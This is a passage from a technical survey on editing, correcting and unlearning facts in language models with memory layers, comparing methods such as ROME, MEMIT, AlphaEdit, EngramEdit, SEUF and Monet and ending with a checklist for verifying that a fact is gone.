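A model may forget little because it has learned little, as when Gupta and colleagues' TF-IDF version gained 0.2 points. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A small network, trained in advance, writes a removable patch to the n-gram table without computing gradients. In Wu's test on the same seven languages, later writes reduced accuracy on earlier ones by at most about half a percentage point. But after the writes, the model gave 12 fewer correct answers out of 448, and it recalled only 23% to 25% of the examples written to the table.

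A model can also learn to recall a written fact only when the question uses the wording from training. In a 0.6-billion-parameter prototype, Wu's writing network kept all 16 test facts after a second round of writing, while ordinary gradient updates to the same table kept two to four. But when Wu paraphrased the question, the model did no better than with an empty memory, a failure that testing only the trained wording would have missed. An engineer should also retest old facts after each new batch, since the gradient updates lost most of theirs after one further write.

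Another warning sign is a small group of slots that changes in every batch. In the larger model, eight rows for common formatting phrases accounted for over 98% of the drift on maths problems at the layer where the table feeds in. Wu's patches to those rows had grown to 4 to 12 times the size of the original rows. In a product-key memory, such slots would show up in the update lists. If they serve the prompt format, adding text in that format to the background should lower their ranking.

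Sometimes the right row changes but the gate suppresses the effect. *User as Engram* (2026) compares ways of writing 100 facts per user into the n-gram rows of a small model. Vectors calculated without training pointed in the right direction, but the gate shrank them so much that the correct answer ranked first only 6% of the time.

Finally, an engineer should compare the whole table before and after an update. Gupta and colleagues describe unselected slots as frozen during each step, but they trained with AdamW, which can change a slot whose gradient is zero unless the code prevents it. If slots outside the recorded list have changed, the engineer can't use the list to tell which texts the update might affect.

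## Correcting a fact that the model already holds

Adding a fact only requires the right answer to appear, but a correction also has to stop the old one. Suppose an engineer wants a model that gives Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace to answer "Lisbon" instead. Every wording of the question should then lead to Lisbon. Some related answers should also change, such as the country of her birth, while her husband's name and Ernest Rutherford's birthplace should stay the same. (Researchers usually test with false answers like this one because the model is unlikely to have given them before, so success can be credited to the edit.)

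Correcting a fact is harder than adding a new one, because the new answer has to become more likely than the old one. If the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and "Lisbon" 0.001, the edit has to raise the odds of Lisbon against Warsaw 900-fold to make the two equally likely. If the model had not learned the fact and its top guess had a probability of 0.05, with Lisbon still at 0.001, a 50-fold increase would be enough.

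The TriviaQA experiments by Lin and colleagues mostly tested learning true facts rather than replacing answers the model already held. Training may have corrected some confident wrong answers, but the researchers didn't report those cases separately. Most research on replacing a held answer concerns dense layers, so dense layers provide the baseline.

### Rewriting a dense layer

The standard methods are ROME (2022), which edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT (2023), which edits many together. Both change $W$, the output matrix of a dense layer, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. Cai and colleagues describe the shared procedure:

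1. Choose a layer and a token, usually the last token of the subject's name.
2. Find an output $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Lisbon". To do this, freeze the model, add an adjustable vector to the layer's output at that token, and train only this vector. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Marie Curie is a".
3. Change $W$ so that the layer produces $v^*$ without the added vector.

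For step 3, let $k$ be the list of neuron coefficients at the chosen token, so the layer's output is $Wk$. For several facts, collect these lists as the columns of a matrix $K$ and the target outputs as the columns of $V^*$. A further matrix $K_0$ holds coefficients from ordinary text, where the output should stay the same. The update $\Delta$ minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K-V^*\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \Delta K_0\rVert^2$$

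The first term measures how far the new outputs are from their targets, and the second penalises changes on ordinary text. With $R=V^*-WK$ and $C=\lambda K_0K_0^{\top}$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta=RK^{\top}(KK^{\top}+C)^{-1}$$

This is the MEMIT update for one layer, and the full method spreads the change over several. For a single fact, $K$ is just $k$, $R$ is a single vector $r$, and the formula simplifies to

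$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1+k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

This moves the output only part of the way to its target. ROME requires an exact match, which removes the 1 from the denominator. The update has rank one, so every change it makes to the layer's output is a multiple of $r$.

The same formula gives the side effects. At a token with coefficients $x$, ROME changes the output by

$$r\cdot\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

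If $C$ is the identity matrix, $k=(1,1,0)$ and $x=(1,0,1)$, this token gets half of the correction meant for Curie. Such overlap is hard to avoid when thousands of neurons are active at every token. AlphaEdit (2025) restricts the update to directions that $K_0$ doesn't use, so the output stays exactly the same for the sampled text but may change for other text.

The model processes text from left to right, so "Marie Curie was born in" and "Marie Curie was married to" produce identical coefficients at "Curie". Both prompts therefore get the full correction, and the later layers have to apply it only to the one about her birthplace.

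### How well dense edits hold up

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) repeated the original experiments and extended them to newer models. The table gives results after 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true answers with false ones. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts for which the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and generalisation is the same percentage for paraphrases of those prompts. Specificity is measured on prompts about closely related subjects.

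| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity before | Specificity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-J 6B | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 55.2 |

The original results held up on these measures, but the method doesn't work on every model. Suresh and Hariharan think it failed on Gemma 2 because that model normalises the output of its feed-forward layer, so a change in $W$ doesn't have the proportional effect the derivation assumes. It also failed on Phi-3, but that model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones before editing.

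The original paper stopped at 3,000 edits. At 5,000, Suresh and Hariharan measured an efficacy of 48% to 49% in all four models they tested. Since the measure compares two answers, a broken model could score about that much by chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. This is hard to explain as a real recovery, and they leave open whether the result reflects a fault in the evaluation. But Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by 10,000 edits, which is separate evidence of damage.

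The edited models also produced incoherent text. The researchers replaced a faulty text-generation function, but the problem remained and they couldn't establish the cause. A model can evidently rank "Lisbon" above "Warsaw" on a test and still fail to write a usable paragraph about Curie.

AlphaEdit protects sampled text exactly, but this protection doesn't seem to extend far beyond that text. In the noise test by Liu and colleagues described earlier, AlphaEdit's similarity score in GPT-2 XL was 68, only slightly better than MEMIT's 65, while ROME scored 54.

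CounterFact's specificity score also misses damage to other facts about the same subject. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, asked MEMIT-edited models about a different property of the edited subject. The models rated the newly inserted answer as more likely than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% when the question was about the same property of a different subject. Some of these errors presumably come from facts the models never knew, but the difference is large. It fits the observation that the same correction can be applied at Curie's name in every question about her.

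Ye, Yang and colleagues argue that the edit data can't determine how a model should answer other questions. A model that has learned "Curie was born in Lisbon" and a model that answers "Lisbon" to anything about Curie both fit the edited prompt, so the editing method has to favour one. They suggest relying on the model's reasoning for logical consequences, since a recent chat model can recall "Lisbon" and then work out her country of birth. They observed this with several models and editing methods, and more capable models did it better.

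Making the edit in more places also has drawbacks. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits to several layers of GPT-J at once, using 100 CounterFact cases. The scores included clear failures once the edits covered six layers.

### Does an edit have to go where the fact is?

ROME's edit location comes from causal tracing, the method described earlier. The tracing runs corrupted the subject's name, then restored hidden states to find which ones brought back most of the correct answer's probability.

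In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed, and found that it hardly does. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing showed little evidence of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. One plausible reason is that each layer adds its output to a shared hidden state, so a large output from one layer can override what another contributes. The choice of layer still matters. In preliminary experiments for *LSTMem*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that editing at different depths could have substantially different downstream effects.

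Part of this finding would probably apply to slots. An engineer could override "Warsaw" by writing to slots that never held it, as long as the model reads them when answering the question. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited slots held the old answer. A slot that the model doesn't read can't affect the answer, so the access log is essential for choosing where to edit. Evidence that a slot stores the old fact may be much less useful. Correcting a fact doesn't necessarily delete it. If "Warsaw" is also in the dense layers, the model could still give that answer whenever it doesn't read the edited slots.

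Nobody appears to have tested this on a product-key layer. A researcher could take a few hundred facts, zero each slot that the model reads for the question, and record how much less likely the old answer becomes. They could then edit each of those slots separately, with the same limit on the size of the change, and record how much more likely the new answer becomes. If Hase and colleagues' result carries over, the effect of zeroing a slot would add little to what the read weights already predict about the effect of editing it.

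### Changing only the values

The dense derivation can be adapted to a memory layer by replacing $k$ with $s$, the list of read weights for all million slots, and $W$ with the table of values. Almost every entry of $s$ is zero. Leaving the gate aside for the moment, a correction would work as follows:

1. Write the question and several statements of the fact in different words. Log which slots each one reads at the last token of the name, or just before the answer.
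2. Freeze the model and train one adjustable vector $\delta$, added to the layer's weighted sum, until every wording leads to "Lisbon".
3. Divide $\delta$ among the values of the slots that these wordings read, with larger penalties for changing slots that general text often uses.
4. Search the access log for other texts that read the changed slots, and retest the most affected ones.

For a single wording with equal and very small penalties, step 3 changes the value of slot $i$ by

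$$u_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,\delta$$

Spreading an edit over more slots doesn't necessarily make the change to each one small. If three slots have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their values change by about $1.32\,\delta$, $0.79\,\delta$ and $0.53\,\delta$. Multiplied by the slots' weights, these changes add up to $\delta$. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 32 slots, each value has to change by the full $\delta$.

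If the model reads the edited slots with weights $s'_i$ while processing another text, the memory layer's output changes by $\sum_i s'_iu_i$, where $u_i$ is the change to the value in slot $i$. The edit therefore doesn't affect the layer's output for any text that avoids those slots, and this protection doesn't require a projection like the one AlphaEdit has to calculate to protect a sample of text.

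In a model with one memory layer, an engineer can calculate how an edit would change the layer's output for any logged text before saving it, because changing the stored values doesn't affect which slots the model reads or how it weights them. The engineer can then use the log to rank the texts most at risk. With several memory layers, the engineer has to run the model again, because the edit can change what later memory layers read.

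### Shared values, gates and missed wordings

When several facts share a slot, editing one can partly undo an earlier edit to another. Suppose the questions about Curie's and Rutherford's birthplaces each put half their weight on a shared slot and half on a slot of their own. Suppose also that the required corrections are $b$ for Curie and $-b$ for Rutherford, since opposite corrections conflict most. Editing Curie first adds $b$ to the shared slot and to her own. Editing Rutherford next subtracts $1.5\,b$ from the shared slot and from his own. This completes Rutherford's correction but reduces Curie's to a quarter of the required size. Solving for both edits together avoids the conflict, because it leaves the shared slot unchanged and adds $2b$ to Curie's own slot and $-2b$ to Rutherford's.

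This only protects facts that the engineer includes in the calculation. If the common slot also helps the model recall the symbol for tin, the calculation has to include that fact too, or at least penalise changes to the slot.

The gate used by Lin and colleagues complicates step 2 because it can shrink or reverse any component of a value. A correction that works in one sentence could therefore move the output in the wrong direction in another. The engineer should define the target after the gate and solve for all the wordings together. For a single memory layer, this problem is still linear because the gate depends on the layer's input, not on the stored values.

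Paraphrases are probably the most serious limit. If a paraphrase reads none of the edited slots, the correction has no effect on it, and if it puts half as much weight on them, the correction may be too weak to overcome "Warsaw". Covering more wordings means editing more slots, and each additional slot can affect other texts. Redirecting the reads instead is hard because the half-keys are shared, so moving one affects a whole row or column.

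### Edits to a hashed table

Cai and colleagues provide the closest direct test, although their method, EngramEdit, edits n-gram rows instead of product-key slots. It first finds the correction needed for the subject's name, then solves for one change per row across all the facts and wordings in a batch. It penalises changes more heavily for short or common n-grams. The team applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches to LongCat-Flash-Lite and compared EngramEdit with other editors on the same model.

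| Editor | What it changes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | The model's experts | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning, name only | Rows read at the end of the name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all tokens | Rows read anywhere in the prompt | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| EngramEdit | Rows read at the end of the name | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

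Both methods that changed only the rows for the name kept specificity within two points of the original. Fine-tuning the rows for the whole prompt lowered it by about 20 points, so protecting other facts depends on the choice of rows as well as the use of a lookup table.

EngramEdit's advantage in generalisation comes partly from generated paraphrases, but fine-tuning the name rows with the same paraphrases still generalised less well. When Cai and colleagues solved for each wording separately instead of together, EngramEdit's generalisation fell from 97.0 to 72.8, and its efficacy on ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 97.3 to 57.4. These drops are strong evidence that conflicts over shared entries matter in practice.

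Only about 2% of the held-out paraphrases read none of the rows that the method had changed for that fact, but they accounted for half of all failures to generalise. A product-key layer might miss more often, because its learned queries can vary with the whole sentence, while in an n-gram table most wordings share the rows that contain only the name.

How well an edit carried over to a fact's logical consequences depended on whether the model reasoned step by step. Cai and colleagues tested this with edits from 3,000 cases in MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts. When the model answered directly, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning. When the model reasoned step by step, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest alternative. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate steps, which can contain the phrases that retrieve the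 edited rows. An engineer who corrects Curie's birthplace should therefore test her country of birth both with and without written reasoning.

The specificity score of 85.2 is less reassuring for other facts about the same subject, because CounterFact's specificity prompts are about related subjects. EngramEdit changes rows that the model reads whenever Curie's name appears in the same local phrase, so the method could have the problem that Ye, Yang and colleagues found with MEMIT. The penalty for changing the continuation of "Marie Curie is a" may help, but only a direct test with questions about her husband or her Nobel Prizes would show whether EngramEdit has this problem.

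LongCat-Flash-Lite also adds its n-gram rows without a context-dependent gate, unlike the DeepSeek and Qwen models described earlier. In those models, editing a row can also change its gate. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated models, but all their experiments use the ungated model.

### Swapping one entity for another

Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, edit a simpler kind of table. Recall that a SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the hidden state. STEM looks up the first number in a row that belongs to the current token and computes the second as usual:

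$$y=W_d\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_gx)\odot U[t]\big)$$

Here $U[t]$ is the row for token $t$, and each STEM layer has its own table. Sadhukhan and colleagues trained models based on 350-million- and 1-billion-parameter designs. Most of these models use STEM in a third of their feed-forward layers.

The STEM researchers edit a model by making its STEM layers use another entity's rows, while leaving the prompt unchanged. With Germany's rows in place of Spain's, the prompt "Country: Spain" led the model to write about Berlin instead of Madrid. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the researchers repeat or leave out rows, add padding, or use the average of the new entity's rows for every token of the old name. In other examples, the edited model gave the United States the capital of the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom or California.

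These demonstrations show that the rows strongly influence which entity the model writes about, but they are weak evidence that individual facts can be corrected. The section on editing presents a few examples and gives no total number of edits, success rate or specificity score. The swap also replaces everything the rows contribute about an entity, so someone who only wanted to change Spain's capital might change its language and currency as well. Making the change permanent would cause further problems, because the United States, the United Kingdom and United Airlines share a single row for "United" in each layer.

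### The comparison that would settle it

No published study appears to test counterfactual edits in a product-key or PEER layer, and there seems to be no comparison with dense editing on the same benchmark and model size. EngramEdit's results look much better than AlphaEdit's on Llama 3, but the choice of model can account for much of such a gap. AlphaEdit's specificity fell by about 20 points on Llama 3 but only four on Qwen2.5 3B. LongCat-Flash-Lite is also far larger than any model in the AlphaEdit reproduction.

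A fair test would start with a dense model and a product-key model of about 1.3 billion parameters, like those Lin and colleagues used, trained on the same text. Researchers would select CounterFact facts that both models answer correctly, then apply MEMIT and AlphaEdit to the dense model and value editing to the product-key model's memory. Every method should get the same paraphrases. Running MEMIT on the product-key model's remaining dense layers would help separate the effect of the memory from other differences between the two models.

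The researchers should measure results after 1, 100, 2,000 and 10,000 edits. In addition to the usual scores, they should test other facts about the edited subjects, logical consequences of the edits, and the quality of freely written text. Before comparing the damage, they should adjust the strength of the edits so that the methods generalise equally well, because a weak edit can score well on specificity by changing very little. If the memory model still lost clearly fewer unrelated facts, including facts about the same subjects, that would be good evidence that slots make corrections safer. If its advantage disappeared once value editing covered enough wordings, its apparent precision would have come from failing to apply the correction to paraphrases.

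## Removing a fact and checking that it is gone

An engineer who changes Marie Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Lisbon in a model can leave traces of the old answer, as long as the model never outputs it. Traces matter more when the aim is to remove private data, copyrighted text or instructions for building a weapon. The model should then respond as if it had never been trained on the material, even when someone tries to recover it.

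Engineers can try to remove a fact in three main ways. They can change the memory slots found for that fact, or switch off a whole group of units used for a subject. They can also train separate parameters on each body of text, then delete the parameters for a given text on request.

### Blanking or retraining the slots

The simplest way to remove a fact is to find its core set and zero the values of the highest-ranked slots. This erases whatever those slots held, but the model may still produce the fact. Suppose the model's log-odds for "Warsaw" over "Kraków" are 5, with 3 coming from the memory slots and 2 from the dense layers. Zeroing the slots lowers the odds from about 148 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and the model still answers "Warsaw".

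The remaining copy may be in an attention layer, which an access log for a memory layer doesn't cover. In *Don't Forget!*, most of the parameters whose removal erased memorised passages were in attention layers. A differently worded question may also make the model read slots that the engineer never blanked.

Blanking can also destroy unrelated knowledge, such as the symbol for tin, if it shares slots with Curie's birthplace. Retraining the slots is gentler. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues give the usual form of the problem in *SEUF* (2024), and restricting it to the values $V_S$ of the chosen slots gives

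$$\min_{V_S}\;\ell_f(V_S;D_f)+\lambda\,\ell_r(V_S;D_r)$$

$D_f$ is the text to forget, $D_r$ is the text whose knowledge the model should keep, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten $D_f$, and $\ell_r$ is low when it still handles $D_r$ well. If $D_r$ includes questions about tin, training can remove the birthplace from the shared slots while keeping the symbol, but it may not protect facts that $D_r$ leaves out.

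One common choice of $\ell_f$, gradient ascent, keeps making the correct answer less likely for as long as training continues. A model trained on Curie's nationality but not her birthplace might give Warsaw a probability of 30%. If the retrained model gives Warsaw 0.01% and every other large Polish city several percent, anyone comparing the cities can work out the answer. A better target is the distribution of answers from a model that never learned the fact.

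No one appears to have published a test of removing a fact from a product-key layer, either by blanking memory slots or by retraining. The nearest evidence on retraining comes from mixture-of-experts models, whose experts are far larger than individual memory slots.

### Retraining one expert

Zhuang and colleagues applied four standard unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. They took the material to be forgotten from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and measured general ability with MMLU. The methods mostly worked better on the dense models. In Qwen, gradient ascent lowered the WMDP score from 41.9% to 29.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%.

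The cause seems to be a change in which experts the models used. As training went on, the routers began sending text the models were meant to forget to experts that had rarely handled it before. The loss fell, but training left the experts that held the knowledge largely intact and damaged unrelated ones. The routing changed even when the routers were frozen, because changing an expert in one layer alters the hidden state that the next router receives.

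This problem doesn't arise in a model with a single memory layer if training changes only the stored values, because the model still reads the same slots. With several memory layers, an engineer should compare the access logs from before and after training. If the model no longer reads the original slots when answering the question, their contents may be intact but unused.

SEUF, the researchers' solution, works in four steps:

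1. Run a sample of the text to be forgotten, of more than 100,000 tokens, through the model.
2. Average the routing score of every expert and pick the single highest-scoring one in the whole model.
3. Train only that expert and its router with any existing unlearning method.
4. Add a penalty that keeps the router choosing that expert throughout.

This changes about 0.06% of the parameters in either model. In Qwen, gradient ascent with SEUF gave about the same WMDP score as before, 29.9%, but kept MMLU at 50.1%. With RMU, a different unlearning method, the WMDP score fell to 25.4% and MMLU stayed at 53.5%.

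SEUF probably doesn't remove the knowledge, however. On the WMDP text, between six and nine of DeepSeek's 64 experts handled most of the tokens in each layer. If the hazardous knowledge was spread over them, retraining one expert in one layer can't have erased it all. A control in the same study supports this doubt. When the researchers applied RMU to a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek, the score on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, fell from 53.8% to 11.8%. Choosing the expert by its routing score lowered the RWKU score further, to 1.3%, but on WMDP the random expert led to a slightly lower score (27.2% against 28.6%). Changing one expert can evidently block an answer that the expert didn't store, just as an edit can override a fact held in another layer.

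Zhuang and colleagues also attacked the retrained DeepSeek model with 400 prompts, each optimised over 5,000 steps to make it answer. The score stayed at 1%. This is good evidence that the model resists one strong kind of prompt attack, but someone who has its parameters can retrain it, and retraining may quickly restore blocked knowledge.

### Removing experts by subject

Switching off many small experts at once avoids retraining altogether. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built a model for this purpose. Every feed-forward layer has 262,144 experts, which the model assembles from two lists of 512 parts. In one version, the lower part $i$ contains a small set of neurons and the upper part $j$ contains their output vectors:

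$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b_i)+c_j$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are constant vectors. The router scores the two lists separately, and an expert's weight is the product of its two parts' scores. Another version splits each expert's neurons into two halves instead, and predicts text slightly better. Monet builds its experts from the grid, so its number of parameters grows with the square root of the number of experts, whereas PEER uses the same grid to find experts that each have their own parameters.

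The parts $U_i$ and $V_j$ are each shared by 512 experts, so switching off expert $(i,j)$ only stops the model from using that pair together. The parameters remain in the file, and anyone who removes the block gets the expert back. By contrast, a product-key slot has its own value vector, which an engineer can erase.

Park and colleagues chose an expert for a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice its probability for any of the other 13. The 1.4-billion-parameter model makes six routing decisions, each reused for four layers, which gives about 1.57 million experts to choose from. Of these, 39,551 (2.5%) met the threshold for biology and 118,407 (7.5%) for history.

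The researchers switched off each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on all 14 subjects in MMLU. They ran similar experiments on a dense model of about the same size, on OLMoE, and on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. The table gives the average change in accuracy in percentage points, calculated from their published results for each pair of subjects.

| Model | What the researchers switched off | Subject they targeted | Other subjects |
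|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts that favour the subject | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Dense Llama-style model | Neurons that favour the subject | −2.2 | −1.1 |
| OLMoE | The expert most active on the subject | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders | Features that favour the subject | −4.2 | −4.0 |

Monet is clearly the most selective. Gemma lost about the same amount whichever subject the researchers targeted, so its losses probably come from the autoencoders' imperfect reconstruction. The comparison with the dense model is less fair, because the selection rule picked 6% of its neurons per subject but only 2.2% of Monet's experts. A fairer test would first match the two models' losses on the targeted subject.

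Switching off experts damaged Monet's knowledge selectively but left most of the targeted knowledge in place, as far as MMLU can measure. Monet's accuracy on MMLU was only about 34% to 35% before the experiment, and guessing gives 25%, so the average loss of 2.7 points is less than a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. The largest loss was 5.5 points, in chemistry. The loss in law was 0.8 points, although the researchers had switched off more experts for law than for chemistry. Some of these figures rest on very few questions. The loss of 4.1 points in engineering, for example, amounts to six questions out of 145.

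Accuracy also fell in related subjects. Removing the chemistry experts lowered biology accuracy by 2.4 points. Some of that drop may be unavoidable because biology questions can require chemistry, so a test of neighbouring knowledge has to allow for this.

The results for programming languages are stronger. Park and colleagues trained a version of Monet on code and measured the share of problems that it could solve in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the experts for one language lowered this share in that language by between 9.1 points (JavaScript) and 30.6 points (Python), and in the others by 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. Allowing 100 attempts makes this a good test of removal, because it can detect an ability that the model shows only occasionally. But the model may still have some of the lost Python ability and be unable to access it. When asked to complete a Python function that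 returns a string's length, the changed model wrote something closer to C, which suggests that it had trouble producing the language rather than solving the problem.

Toxic output was harder to remove. The researchers removed the experts whose routing scores correlated most strongly with the toxicity of the text. Before removal, 92.6% of a set of challenging prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. Removing 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 76.8% with no loss on eight general benchmarks. Removing 14.4% reduced it to 56.4% but lowered the benchmark average from 47.8% to 46.7%.

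Park and colleagues describe their selection rules as basic, and better rules might remove more. The rules also target whole subjects. Switching off 39,551 experts made the model slightly worse at biology, so the method as tested isn't suited to removing a single fact, such as one person's birthplace, although the same selection could in principle start from a much narrower set of texts. The experiments also don't test how quickly retraining would restore what the model lost.

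### Giving each source its own parameters

Both approaches so far start from a trained model and must then find where the knowledge is stored. Pouransari and colleagues instead use hierarchical memories, assigning text to parameters before training begins. In one configuration, a 160-million-parameter base model, called the anchor, can access a bank of 4.6 billion memory parameters arranged in blocks at three levels.

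The blocks belong to the nested clusters described earlier, which the researchers built by comparing vector representations of the documents. The three levels have 16, 256 and 4,096 clusters. When the model trains on a document about radium, it reads and updates only one block at each level, about 18 million parameters in all. Because each document's blocks are fixed in advance, a developer can list every document used to train a given block.

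Pouransari and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore remove data by deleting the corresponding blocks, and that owning text could translate into owning parameters. This would be difficult because the clusters group documents by topic, so two publishers who write about radium share blocks, while one newspaper's archive is spread over thousands of them. With 3.2 billion training documents, even a third-level block is shared by an average of about 780,000 documents. Deleting it to remove one article would also remove what the model learned there from the others. The article would also have helped train a block at each of the two broader levels, shared by about 12.5 million and 200 million documents.

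They tested this idea only once, by blocking parts of the memory rather than deleting them. They asked a 410-million-parameter anchor with a larger bank for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. When they stopped it from retrieving the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, accuracy fell from 70% to 20%, so the model relied heavily on those blocks. But they don't report what else the model lost, and a sixteenth of that bank is about 800 million parameters, nearly twice the size of the anchor. They call the result preliminary.

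The anchor can also hold its own copy of a fact. In another comparison, Pouransari and colleagues replaced the topic blocks with a single generic block of the same size, trained on text of all kinds. The 160-million-parameter model averaged 35.7% on tests of specific knowledge with the generic block, compared with 40.3% with its topic blocks. For the largest anchor, with 1.4 billion parameters, the figures were 51.3% and 54.9%. Guessing accounts for part of these scores, since several tests are multiple-choice, but much of the knowledge tested was evidently available without the topic blocks.

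The clearest example of removal comes from researchers who added memory blocks to three released models. They froze the original models and trained only the new blocks, so detaching the blocks restores each original model exactly.

| Base model | Atomic numbers correct with memory | After detaching the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 90.4% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.6% | 96.6% |

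Deleting the memory would remove nearly all of this knowledge from the Gemma model and none from the Llama model, because Llama already had it. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully report that the whole memory was gone.

Pouransari and colleagues mention two related designs that divide the parameters differently. FlexOlmo combines a publicly trained expert with exchangeable experts trained on private data, so it comes closer to storing each owner's data separately. MemSinks reserves a share of each feed-forward layer's neurons, such as 30%, for memorised text and discards these neurons before anyone uses the model. Discarding them could help with privacy in general, but it doesn't let an owner choose which text to withdraw later.

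### What a developer can certify

A developer can prove that a block or slot has been deleted from every copy of the model they control by comparing the parameter files before and after. This comparison cannot show whether the model still contains the fact, which has to be tested empirically.

Deletion guarantees more when only one block trained on a text and no other parameters changed while that block was attached. Deleting the block then gives exactly the model that would have existed without the text. If the anchor keeps training with the block attached, as it does in several of Pouransari and colleagues' experiments, the block influences what the anchor learns, and deleting the block later can't undo that influence.

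Even this guarantee covers only the removal of a particular text, and the model may still know the facts in it. If a museum withdraws its page about Curie and the developer deletes the only block trained on it, the model may still have learned from an encyclopaedia that she was born in Warsaw. This is the right outcome for a copyright claim, where the museum wants its own page out of the model, but it would be a failure if the aim were to remove dangerous knowledge that many documents contain.

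The conditions don't hold for a product-key memory trained in the ordinary way, because the dense layers and the memory learned from the same text. The best case is a fact that an engineer added later through sparse memory fine-tuning. If the engineer saved the old values and the model hasn't changed since, restoring them recovers the earlier model exactly. If later updates changed the same slots, the engineer can only subtract the changes recorded for that fact and test the result.

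An engineer can get the same guarantee with a dense model by storing new knowledge in a separate LoRA adapter, keeping the original weights frozen, and later deleting the adapter. The advantage of slots and blocks is that they could offer this for many sources at once, each with its own small set of parameters. For knowledge from pretraining, dense models face the same problem of surviving copies, and the comparisons so far are mixed. Zhuang and colleagues found dense models easier to unlearn than mixture-of-experts models using 2024 methods, while Park and colleagues found a dense model less selective than Monet. The most precise erasures in *Don't Forget!* also show that very narrow removal doesn't require a lookup table.

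### A checklist for judging removal

The ideal comparison is a model trained without the fact, but training one usually takes too much compute. A workable substitute is to ask the original model about people who rarely appear in its training data. If it gives "Warsaw" as the birthplace of 30% of obscure Polish scientists, the edited model should give that answer for Curie roughly 30% of the time.

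| Check | Example for Curie's birthplace | Sign that the fact remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Ask 100 times with random sampling | "Warsaw" appears clearly more often than the guessing rate |
| Paraphrases | Use new wordings and other languages | Any of them brings the answer back |
| Indirect questions | Ask which airport is nearest to her birthplace, or which famous physicists came from Warsaw | The model answers correctly, with or without written reasoning |
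| Multiple choice | Offer Warsaw, Kraków, Łódź and Poznań in changing order | The model picks Warsaw clearly more or less often than an uninformed model would |
| Access log | Compare the slots read before and after the change | The model now avoids the old slots, and their contents are intact |
| Short retraining | Train on related facts that don't give the answer away | "Warsaw" returns |
| Neighbouring facts | Ask about her husband, her Nobel Prizes and Rutherford's birthplace | (A fall here shows collateral damage) |
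| Unrelated text | Measure prediction error on text that reads the changed slots and on text that doesn't | (A rise here shows collateral damage) |

Multiple-choice questions often detect knowledge that open questions miss, because the model only has to pick out the answer. They can also show that the removal has suppressed the right answer too strongly. If a model picks the right option only 5% of the time on four-choice questions about many removed facts, it must still hold information about which option is right, since guessing would give about 25%.

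The retraining test needs the most care, because a model trained on the sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw" will learn it whether or not any trace of the fact remained. An engineer who has removed 100 birthplaces can instead retrain the model on 50 of them and test it on the other 50. If a model that was never trained on these facts would guess 10% of those correctly and the retrained model gets 60%, most of the information was still there, and the removal had only blocked access to it.

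For a single fact, the engineer can make two copies of the model and teach one that Curie was born in Warsaw and the other that she was born in Kraków. Both are plausible guesses for a Polish scientist. The engineer then compares how much the log-odds of each answer rise per training step, since the two may start from different levels. If "Warsaw" rises much faster, the model probably kept a trace of the original fact. The engineer should repeat this with people whose birthplaces the model never learned, in case it learns "Warsaw" faster for any Polish name.

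Retraining should update every parameter. If only the memory layer is updated, the test may miss a copy of the fact in the dense layers that full retraining would make usable again. The test should also be repeated with several training lengths and learning rates, because a fact that is still gone after ten steps may return after a hundred.

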